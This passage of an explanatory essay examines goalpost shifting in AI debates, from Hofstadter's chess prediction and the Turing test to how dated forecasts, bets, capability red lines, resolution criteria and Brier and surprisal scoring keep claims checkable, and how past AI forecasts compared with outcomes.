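# Recorded forecasts, public bets and capability red lines as checks on goalpost shifting in AI

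## What is goalpost shifting, and what is supposed to prevent it?

Goalpost shifting means changing what counts as success, or as danger, after learning the result, without admitting that the result met the old criterion. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often accuse one another of it, because machines keep doing things that many people thought only a human mind could do. Three practices are meant to make goalpost shifting harder: recording dated forecasts, betting publicly on agreed terms, and setting red lines, which specify in advance what response a given AI capability will trigger.

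Chess is the classic case of goalpost shifting. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979, p. 678), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat every human player. A program might one day do so, he thought, but it would be generally intelligent and as moody as a person, and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. In February 1996 Deep Blue, an IBM computer built only for chess, won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won that match but lost the rematch in 1997. In 1996, before the rematch, Hofstadter told the New York Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," in a story archived as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. His 1979 book had put chess among creative pursuits such as composing music,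 but by 1996 he ranked it below music and writing, which he said require a soul.

This is not goalpost shifting on the strict definition, because Hofstadter said openly what he used to think. Other people could also check his prediction because it was in print. The computer scientist Ernest Davis looked up the passage after the match and judged, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, that the event had "thoroughly disproved" it.

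Other people in the same newspaper story are harder to classify. In 1996 the philosopher John Searle called chess a trivial game in mathematical terms, since both players have perfect information, and put Deep Blue in the same class as a pocket calculator. He had already written a book against the possibility of mechanical thought, so he may not have changed his standard, unless he had once treated chess as a serious test. Only a statement from before the match could settle that. People can also loosen their criteria in a machine's favour. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade. He conceded that he had been wrong, and that he had expected computers to win by selective search, the human way of looking only at promising moves, rather than by brute calculation. But he also argued that Deep Blue was selective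 enough to count as thinking. We would need to check what he wrote in 1957 to tell whether he was reading his old criterion fairly or generously.

Goalpost shifting differs from hindsight bias, which is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was and to misremember their own forecasts. Someone who doubted for years that a computer could win at chess, and now says "I always knew it would", is showing hindsight bias. Someone who remembers calling it impossible, but now insists that it was never a real test, has changed the standard, which is goalpost shifting. Davis recognized that hindsight bias might affect his own account. He wrote that Hofstadter's prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, but only "if memory serves" and "20/20 hindsight" was not deceiving him. He offered no note from 1979 that could settle the question.

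The two faults probably help each other along. People who no longer remember holding the old standard have nothing to admit, and can shift in perfectly good faith. (Psychologists can measure hindsight bias only because they collect people's forecasts before the event and ask for them again afterwards.)

### The AI effect, and when a demotion is fair

The AI effect is the pattern in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. In *CV*, a page on his website, the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates his formulation of it to about 1970 and says people misquote it. The popular version is that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but what he said was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version concerns what the field gets credit for, whereas Tesler meant that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence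 they take to be unique, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Hofstadter discussed Tesler's theorem on page 601 of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, 77 pages before his chess prediction, but still followed the pattern himself seventeen years later.

Some experimental evidence supports Tesler's explanation. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Monin and Santoro in which half of about 800 people read an article on the AI revolution and the other half read one on the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Readers of the AI article gave higher ratings to traits seen as distinctively human, such as personality, morality and relationships. So a single article can change how essential people consider these traits, even when they have no public position to defend. However, the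 study compared two groups, so it did not show individuals abandoning a criterion they had earlier endorsed. Participants also rated what is essential to being human, which is not quite the same as being intelligent.

In fairness, some early criteria were poor proxies for intelligence. Davis gives the example of Deep Blue, which could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or what checkmate is. It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". People had taken chess as a sign of intelligence because they assumed that nothing could play it well without general understanding. Deep Blue proved that assumption false, so chess lost its value as a sign.

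Time's *How Hard Is Chess* reaches the same conclusion with a weaker argument. The essay argues that nobody thinks a calculator has a mind because it can do arithmetic; people conclude that arithmetic doesn't need one, and Deep Blue shows the same about chess. But this reasoning could dismiss any test, because anyone who assumes that a machine has no mind can count each success as a discovery about the task. Davis's argument is better because it rests on separate failures that a person could have checked at the time, and that a later machine might not share.

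A good reason to stop treating a task as a test of intelligence doesn't change whether an earlier forecast about it was correct. Hofstadter was right to stop treating chess as a mark of general intelligence, but he had still made a prediction that failed. Much of the confusion in these arguments seems to come from treating a good reason for dropping the test as an excuse for the failed prediction.

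The Turing test raises the same question, with better data. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran five-minute rounds with 284 participants and analysed 1,023 games. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, when told to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old, convinced the interrogator that it was the human in 73% of its games. Without the persona it did so in 36%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, did so in 23%.

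Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that the 2025 Turing test pass barely made the news, and treats the silence as another moved goalpost. That is only partly convincing, because a main objection to the test is decades older than the result. Critics were arguing as early as 1964 that human judges are too easily fooled for the test to measure intelligence, and researchers had largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from CHIA, an AI centre at Cambridge. The new data give the objection some support, since interrogators probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence.

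When no one has written down the criterion, a dispute over whether AI has met it can continue indefinitely. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argued in Nature that the evidence is clear. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises the case, it sets out rising tiers of evidence, from adequate conversation through olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving to revolutionary discoveries, and finds that leading language models have met the first two. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) replied that such claims confuse benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which it says has historically been central to the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first position implies that sceptics have raised the standard, while the second implies that enthusiasts have lowered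 it. Both sides appeal to an older standard, but they never agreed on a written version that would show which of them had changed it.

In September 2026, Terence Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) presented a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept in the first sentence that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but they later call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. This may look like goalpost shifting, because they played down problem-solving within months of machines becoming very good at it. But the idea predates these models. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a similar remark by Bill Thurston, a mathematician who died in 2012.

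The Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, gives evidence for both readings. She agrees that understanding is the point, but writes that mathematicians had never clearly stated their purpose and that the profession judged its young members by their record of solving open problems. The declaration is an open correction, since it acknowledges the capability before changing the emphasis. Nobody recorded in advance whether mathematicians would also change the emphasis if the machines failed.

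### Forecasts, bets and red lines

Experimental scientists can also shift the goalposts, by choosing a hypothesis that fits data they have already seen and presenting it as the original plan. To prevent this, researchers can preregister a study, which means depositing their hypotheses, and usually their planned analyses, in a dated public registry before they collect the data. Anyone can then compare the paper with the plan. Jones and Bergen preregistered their Turing test. Their central hypothesis was that interrogators would not be able to tell the persona-prompted models from real people, and their criterion was a win rate not significantly below the 50% that guessing would produce. Bored interrogators clicking at random would also produce 50%, so the experiment included ELIZA as a check, and interrogators did tend to identify it as a machine. Jones and Bergen also looked for links between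 accuracy and participants' backgrounds, and labelled that analysis exploratory. Preregistration of this kind can fix what counts as passing in an experiment, but not what passing means for machine intelligence. Forecasts, bets and red lines also rely on a dated text written before the result.

A dated forecast records a belief. Scientific American (1990) recounts that in January 1988 a reporter in Paris asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before the year 2000, and he answered, "No way." Ten months later the program Deep Thought beat Grandmaster Bent Larsen at a tournament in Long Beach, California. The question had named an event and a deadline, so there was little left to argue about. Goldberg's page predicts that AI-generated solutions will dominate mathematics for "probably" about 20 years, which someone could roughly check in the 2040s. She also doubts that AI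 will ever be able to introduce the key ideas that further progress needs. That prediction could be proved wrong but never confirmed, because it has no deadline.

A bet records a belief and puts money behind it. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, with the loser's money going to charity. They wrote their own rules, which call for interviews far longer than five minutes, so GPT-4.5's result did not settle the bet. The stakes also give some evidence of how confident each side is. A person who risks *a* to win *b*, and who believes the chance of winning is *p*, expects to gain *pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). Risking 300 dollars to win 100 therefore makes financial sense only for someone at least 75% sure. This is only a lower bound on the belief,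 and a weak one if the sum is small or the bettor mostly wants publicity. A bet also gives an opponent a copy of the terms and a reason to remember them.

A red line records a promise to act. For example, a company might promise to put certain safeguards in place before releasing any model that gives novices serious help towards making a biological weapon. Several leading AI developers have published capability thresholds of roughly this kind. Here goalpost shifting concerns danger instead of success: a company's model reaches the capability the company had called dangerous, and the company then decides that the danger begins at a higher level.

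A forecast fails if it is false, and a promise fails if the person who made it doesn't keep it. A forecaster who was wrong is obliged at most to admit it, and someone can correctly predict the month a dangerous capability will arrive and still do nothing about it. Someone can also make a promise without having any opinion about when its condition will be met. A bet commits the loser to pay, but the payment doesn't change what anyone builds or releases.

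Any of these records can be tested on whether it survives and whether it binds anyone. To survive, a record must keep both its original wording and its meaning. Goldberg's page carries a notice that it "gets updated often", which is good practice for a guide to a fast-moving subject but a poor way to preserve a prediction, unless somebody keeps the old versions. A text's meaning can also drift while its wording stays the same. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and two honest readers could disagree for years about whether a given system qualifies.

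That phrase had financial consequences, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Scientific American reports that the two companies agreed in October 2025 to have an expert panel verify any declaration of AGI. The panel is an adjudicator, a body that decides whether someone has met the criteria. The company making the claim no longer has the final say, though the definition is no more precise than before.

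How far a promise binds the party that made it depends on who can object if it is broken and what consequences they can impose. Hofstadter's prediction is about as well preserved as a record can be, in a printed book with a page number, but it bound nobody. The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI binds both companies because each has money at stake and can take the other to court. A safety threshold that a developer writes for itself has no such counterparty unless a government, a customer or somebody else takes on that role. Otherwise the developer can keep the threshold on its website, agree that a new model has crossed it, and release the model anyway.

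## How must a prediction be written so that it cannot be reread later?

A prediction should be worded so that two people who disagree about AI would give the same verdict on it after the deadline. Such a prediction usually has seven parts: an event, a deadline, a probability, a source of evidence, an adjudicator, a dated copy that other people can see, and rules for edge cases. Forecasters call the written rules for settling a prediction its "resolution criteria", and they call replacing a vague claim with an observable event "operationalisation".

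### The parts of a resolvable prediction

A prediction must name an event that people can check. Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities and build a track record, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. Someone could call almost any bad year a collapse. Metaculus suggests asking instead for the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050, which readers could look up.

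A prediction that something will happen can never be proved wrong if it has no deadline. A deadline of "soon" is hardly better than none, since the forecaster can stretch it every year.

A prediction without a probability is also easy to reinterpret later. Someone who says that AI "could well" win a prize can claim foresight if it does, and point to the word "could" if it doesn't. One listener may take the phrase to mean 30% and another 70%.

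A prediction must rely on a source of evidence that will still exist at the deadline. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest based on the Turing test. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, its organisers discontinued it after the 2019 contest, which had no judges. Metaculus nevertheless opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) in September 2021. The question closed in March 2025 with the verdict "Ambiguous".

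A prediction needs an adjudicator who will settle it when it falls due. After *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* appeared, the writer of many unresolved AI questions told its author of a plan to settle up to 40 overdue ones within weeks. According to a note added 18 months later, this did not happen. Both sides must also accept the adjudicator. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market, left the verdict to agreement among "industry experts". One trader wanted to make a similar bet but refused those terms because they considered industry experts biased.

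A dated public copy stops the forecaster from quietly editing the text. Definitions sometimes need correcting, so Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines* for a dictionary of forecasting terms give each release a version number, as in software. A forecast can then cite the version in force when it was made.

A forecaster who needs to keep a text private for a while, for example because it discusses a dangerous capability, can publish a cryptographic hash of it instead. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same string. When the forecaster later publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The text should include some random characters, because otherwise an opponent could hash every likely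 forecast until one matched. A hash shows that a text existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. Someone could publish hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true, so it helps to state in advance how many forecasts there are on the subject and when the texts will appear.

Edge cases can make a prediction hard to resolve even when it is otherwise well specified. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. By the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the terms did not define "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant". The bettors had to bring in an arbiter to write definitions after much of the evidence was available.

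Detailed rules can also make the same result count for one forecasting question but not for another. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model passed 85% on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) resolved to 20 December 2024. On Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached*, a trader argued that o3 did not qualify because it had cost far more to run than the rules allowed. This difference is not dishonest as long as the cost limit was in the rules from the start.

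### The Person of the Year dispute

In December 2025 Time magazine named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. By then people had bet $55 million on the choice at Polymarket and $19 million at Kalshi, a rival prediction market, according to *The limits of prediction markets* (Lockwood, 2026). The options included Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and "AI" itself, but nobody had anticipated the phrase Time chose.

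Kalshi and Polymarket both ruled that bets on "AI" as Time's Person of the Year had lost because the people who build AI are not themselves AI, according to 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year*. Bettors had put more than $6 million on that option at Polymarket alone. An angry Kalshi user quoted by Kotaku pointed out that "AI" was on the cover and in the title. Polymarket said, in a note that appears in Briefly's *Kalshi users are in an uproar*, that its market concerned the person or thing Time had named, not what the cover depicted.

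The two markets settled bets on individuals differently. The news aggregator AllMind reports that Polymarket paid out on "Other", while Kalshi paid people who had backed Huang, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and others. A bet on Huang therefore lost on Polymarket and won on Kalshi. The person running Manifold's *Who will be TIME Magazine's 2025 Person of the Year?* assigned 12% each to Altman, Musk, Huang and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and 51% to "Other". They reasoned that the rules called for an even split between correct options, and that these four made up half of the eight winners on Wikipedia's list.

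All three rulings are defensible. A group is not the same as any of its members, but it is also natural to say that Huang was one of the people Time honoured. A rule about groups, written before the announcement, would have settled the question. The platforms' dispute procedures did not make up for the lack of one. Lockwood, in an article carried by interest.co.nz, explains that Polymarket puts controversial cases to a vote of holders of a particular cryptocurrency token, whereas Kalshi has no formal system for resolving disputes.

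### Three drafts of one prediction

Suppose someone said in January 2026, "AI will soon do real mathematics." By September, 25 Fields medallists had accepted that language models could solve major outstanding problems, so the speaker could reasonably claim to be right. A sceptic could reply that solving problems isn't real mathematics, and nobody could tell from the sentence which of them was keeping to its original meaning.

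*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a set of forecasts that its author made that same January, and two of them can serve as the first drafts here. The easier one, in slightly fuller words, is:

> Draft 1. By the end of 2026, an AI system will solve the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

This wording closes the loophole in "soon" and stops the speaker from counting routine calculation as mathematics. AI models had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2025, but all had failed on problem 6, usually the hardest, so the threshold was just beyond what they could do. A careful version would also require developers to finish the system before the contest, because a system finished later might have had access to the solutions. Traders argued over a condition of this kind on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International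 Math Olympiad*.

In July 2026 several systems got full marks, so Draft 1 came true beyond dispute. But Draft 1 had left out the word "real". The people who set an Olympiad problem already know the answer, while research is mostly about questions nobody has answered. A harder exam doesn't fix this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, but those problems have known answers too.

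> Draft 2. By the end of 2026, an AI system will write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

The draft now counts only new results, so known answers no longer qualify. But it no longer covers the parts of mathematics that don't come as papers, such as finding a good question or giving a colleague a better way to think about an old one. It also has a new weakness, because it doesn't say who decides what is "good enough".

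The forecast behind this draft had a different problem. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, and the author at first thought the forecast had been beaten. Several people then objected that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper. The author, who had mostly been thinking of the mathematics in January, called the result ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". That ruling was candid and may well be right, but it still involved interpreting the forecast after seeing the result. A survey question in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* avoids the problem of writing because it is about when AI will prove theorems "similar in difficulty" to publishable ones, though somebody would still have to judge the difficulty.

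> Draft 3. By 31 December 2026, an AI system will prove or disprove a statement listed as an open problem in the 1 January 2026 archive of a named public list. The proof-checking program Lean must accept the proof. The developer must publish the full log, and nobody may supply a mathematical step after the first prompt. Three named mathematicians will decide by majority whether the formal statement matches the listed problem and whether anyone had already solved it. If they have not decided by 31 March 2027, the question is void. The forecast probability is 20%.

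This wording removes the ambiguity in "good enough" and makes the writing irrelevant to the outcome. It also excludes hidden human help, rediscovered old solutions, and formal proofs of something slightly different from the listed problem.

This wording no longer requires the result to be important. Some problems are open only because nobody has bothered with them, and solving one of those would satisfy every clause. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the ways questions fail, and this looks like one. A proof that no human understands would also count. The wording would exclude a valuable new theory that solved nothing on the list. The drafter could restrict the list to famous problems, but most professional mathematicians never solve one, and their work is surely real mathematics.

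### Scoring a forecast

The probability in Draft 3 makes it possible to score the forecaster. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Surprisal uses *q*, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

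Surprisal = log₂(1/*q*)

The unit is the bit. One bit is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land heads.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Surprisal if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Surprisal if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 4.3 bits | 0.0025 | 0.07 bits |
| 20% | 0.64 | 2.3 bits | 0.04 | 0.32 bits |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.32 bits | 0.64 | 2.3 bits |

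With both measures, forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes the chance is *b* but announces *p* expects a score of *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*². The slope of this expression with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *b*), so the expected score is lowest when *p* equals *b*.

Brier scores and surprisal differ most for people who are nearly certain. If an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their surprisals are 6.6 and 10 bits. Someone who gave it no chance gets a Brier score of 1 but infinite surprisal, so surprisal is the better measure for people who call things impossible.

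Suppose that one forecaster gave an AI milestone 5%, another gave it 20%, and the milestone was reached. The 20% forecaster did better by 2 bits, because 20% is four times 5%. An observer who had trusted the two equally should now favour the 20% forecaster by four to one. This is fairly weak evidence, because on every similar question where nothing happens, the 5% forecaster gains back about a quarter of a bit, so eight such questions would nearly erase the lead.

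The event doesn't show that the 5% forecaster made a mistake, since things with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Nor does it show that 20% was the right number. Someone who says 99% to everything would have scored better than both on this event. People also often choose an event for this sort of comparison because it happened, which favours whoever gave the higher numbers.

Many questions are needed to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time, and one person always says 70% while another always says 60%. Each question gives the first person an average advantage of only about 0.03 bits, so it takes around 140 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in that person's favour. This assumes the questions are independent, which AI milestones are not, because one year of fast progress can bring many of them forward together.

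Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. As *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so it is more useful to compare forecasters who answered the same questions. No scoring formula can fix an unclear criterion. The January forecast behind Draft 2 gave a probability of about 20%, and whether the AI results count depends on what "write a paper" means. If they count, the forecast's Brier score is 0.64. If they don't, and nothing else meets the criterion by December, the score is 0.04.

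### When a precise criterion drifts from its meaning

A more precise criterion is easier to settle, but there are more ways it can differ from the claim it stood for. Metaculus' *Question Writing* advises writers to match the title to the resolution conditions, and Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has reviewers check that the headline is neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria. It is much harder to keep the two matched for ten years than to match them on the day a question opens.

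One of the best-known AI questions on the site shows how this happens. On 18 January 2020 Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, invited forecasts of the date on which someone would publicly announce such a system. A single unified system has to be able to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
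- do well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes some common sense ("the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big");
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

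The list was sensible at the time. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) said that meeting it would be easier than reaching full human-level intelligence, but that a system would still need impressive general intelligence to succeed in such different domains.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four tests as reportedly met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026): Winograd schemas by GPT-3, the SAT by GPT-4 and the Turing test by GPT-4.5. The question's detailed conditions make the last two doubtful. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text and have little reason to exclude SAT exams. The Loebner contest, on which the Turing test clause was based, no longer exists, and Metaculus administrators have interpreted the clause as requiring adversarial questioning by reasonably well-informed judges.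 The interrogators in GPT-4.5's test seldom probed that hard. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* rates the Turing test as the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one.

The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says the question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020 but remains open because of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Years earlier, a commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible?* remarked that it would be amusing if a text-based system failed on that technicality. General models now finish long video games. *Hurtling through 2026* records that Anthropic's Claude Fable beat *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June 2026. But *Pokémon* isn't one of the question's requirements, and there is little incentive to run a frontier model through a 1980s Atari game under a forecasting question's conditions.

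The Metaculus question was still open in the second half of 2026, when about 1,800 forecasters gave a median date of 3 September 2027. They put half of their probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029.

In February 2021, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" was 2036. In 2023 it was January 2026, which The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes as about 25 years sooner than in early 2020. By October 2025 it had moved back to October 2027, and around June 2026 it was 23 June 2028. The forecast moved more than two years later while AI systems went from Olympiad problems to open research problems. Forecasters may have had several reasons, but most likely they were increasingly predicting when somebody would meet the question's exact resolution criteria. A reader who sees only the headline and the date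 would draw the wrong conclusion about AI.

A question's criteria can also turn out to be too weak for what its headline asks. Metaculus has a stricter question about the first "general AI system", but traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves it will not deserve to be called AGI. Only a handful of people traded in that market, and its resolution depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

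That market and the Atari clause take nearly opposite approaches to a choice that *Systematizing Epistemics* describes. People who write questions can spell out every detail in advance, or they can state a principle and agree on a procedure for deciding the details when they come up. Detailed rules protect against an adjudicator who shifts the goalposts, but they can produce verdicts that nearly everyone thinks are wrong. In the discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a commenter says it is not uncommon on Metaculus for a technicality to override a fairly clear answer, and cites a Kalshi market on debt where many traders lost real money this way. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that people on forecasting sites are constantly gaming the criteria.

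When a prediction's written criteria no longer measure what its author cared about, it is probably better to settle the prediction as written and acknowledge the mismatch openly and separately. Settling it "in spirit" is sometimes fair, but anyone who may set the criteria aside when the spirit seems met may also set them aside when it doesn't, and then the written rules no longer protect anybody. It would help if the author had recorded at the start what the tests were supposed to stand for.

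### The least impressive feat

All of this assumes that someone is willing to name an event. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, describes a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for "the least impressive accomplishment" that they were very confident AI could not manage in the next two years.

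After a silence, the panel gave two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was Winograd schemas, where recent results had been 50 to 60%. The panellist felt quite confident that nobody would reach "80, 90%" within two years. Yudkowsky writes that there was an unexpected breakthrough a few months later. He cites a paper with results of up to 70%, which was submitted at most 44 days after the conference. That was still short of 80%, but it closed a good part of the gap with more than a year left.

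An expert asked only to name something impossible could pick a feat far beyond the state of the art without risking being wrong. The word "least" in the request makes the expert choose something just beyond what they think is possible, where a mistake would show up soon.

Yudkowsky concluded that the panellists had no real model of progress behind their confidence, because anyone who can rule things out for ten years should have weaker predictions ready for the next two. This seems too strong, since people can know that a feat is well out of reach without knowing exactly where the limit lies, and the panellists were asked for the limit. The exchange does show that they hadn't worked out any near-term predictions that others could use to check their long-term ones.

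The two answers are incomplete as records. "80, 90%" leaves open what a result of 85% would mean, and the dishwasher answer doesn't specify how many dishes, in whose kitchen, or how often the robot has to succeed. Yudkowsky doesn't name either panellist, so readers of the essay can't go back to them. A commenter suggested a better method. People surveying machine learning researchers could ask what they were confident AI would not achieve in the next *N* years, then follow up with each of them later.

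## What do dated forecasts show about how far AI outran expectations?

Since 2021, researchers have run several contests and surveys that collect dated, numerical forecasts about AI, and many of these forecasts can now be compared with what happened. Forecasters usually underestimated the results, most of all in mathematics and AI companies' revenue. But they overestimated some results, and a few median forecasts were almost exactly right.

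### Early contests and surveys

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions used to compare models. *AI forecasting two years in* explains that forecasters predicted the best scores as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

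Forecasters badly underestimated the results at the first deadline. Their median for MATH was 12.7%, and the best system scored 50.3%. For MMLU they expected about 57%, and the result was about 67%. In the comments on *AI forecasting one year in*, a contestant pointed out that Hypermind, the forecasting site, limited how widely people could spread their probabilities, so some of the ranges may have been too narrow. The contestant was still 90% sure that, even without that limit, the MATH result would have been above their 95th percentile. Forecasters also had little to extrapolate from. Another commenter recalled that the only MATH results available in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, before anyone had tried having models write out their reasoning on these problems.

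Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did. However, the contest's forecasters overestimated progress on a test of recognising images that an attacker has subtly altered.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a review of an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus. The forecasts narrowly beat chance, and the reviewer found no consistent lean toward overestimating or underestimating progress and no clear pattern behind the biggest misses. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so they provide little evidence of how well people anticipated the progress that followed.

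AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Most of its questions concern distant dates, so for now the answers mainly show how opinion changes. In the 2022 survey, the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2060. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, it was 2047. But a different random group in the 2023 survey was asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, and its median was 2116. The wording made far more difference than a year of rapid progress, so neither date should be treated as what researchers firmly believed.

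In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the median answer as about 2054. He reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

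### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022 to see whether those with opposing views could persuade one another. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

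By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
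| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters had given the July 2025 Olympiad result a probability of about 2% (5.4 bits of surprisal), and experts had given it about 9% (3.5 bits). Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities across all four questions would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the evidence is much weaker than that, because the same advances in language models produced all four results, so they were not independent.

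The experts' lead also disappears across the resolved questions as a whole, where people forecasting in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups were far too optimistic about green technology, so they didn't simply underestimate technology in general. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50.

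Individual forecasters also failed to beat the very simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. Those methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, but assuming no change would have worked terribly for the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual.

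The people who did best on short-run questions did not share a view about the long run. The institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of existential risk.

### Forecasts for 2025

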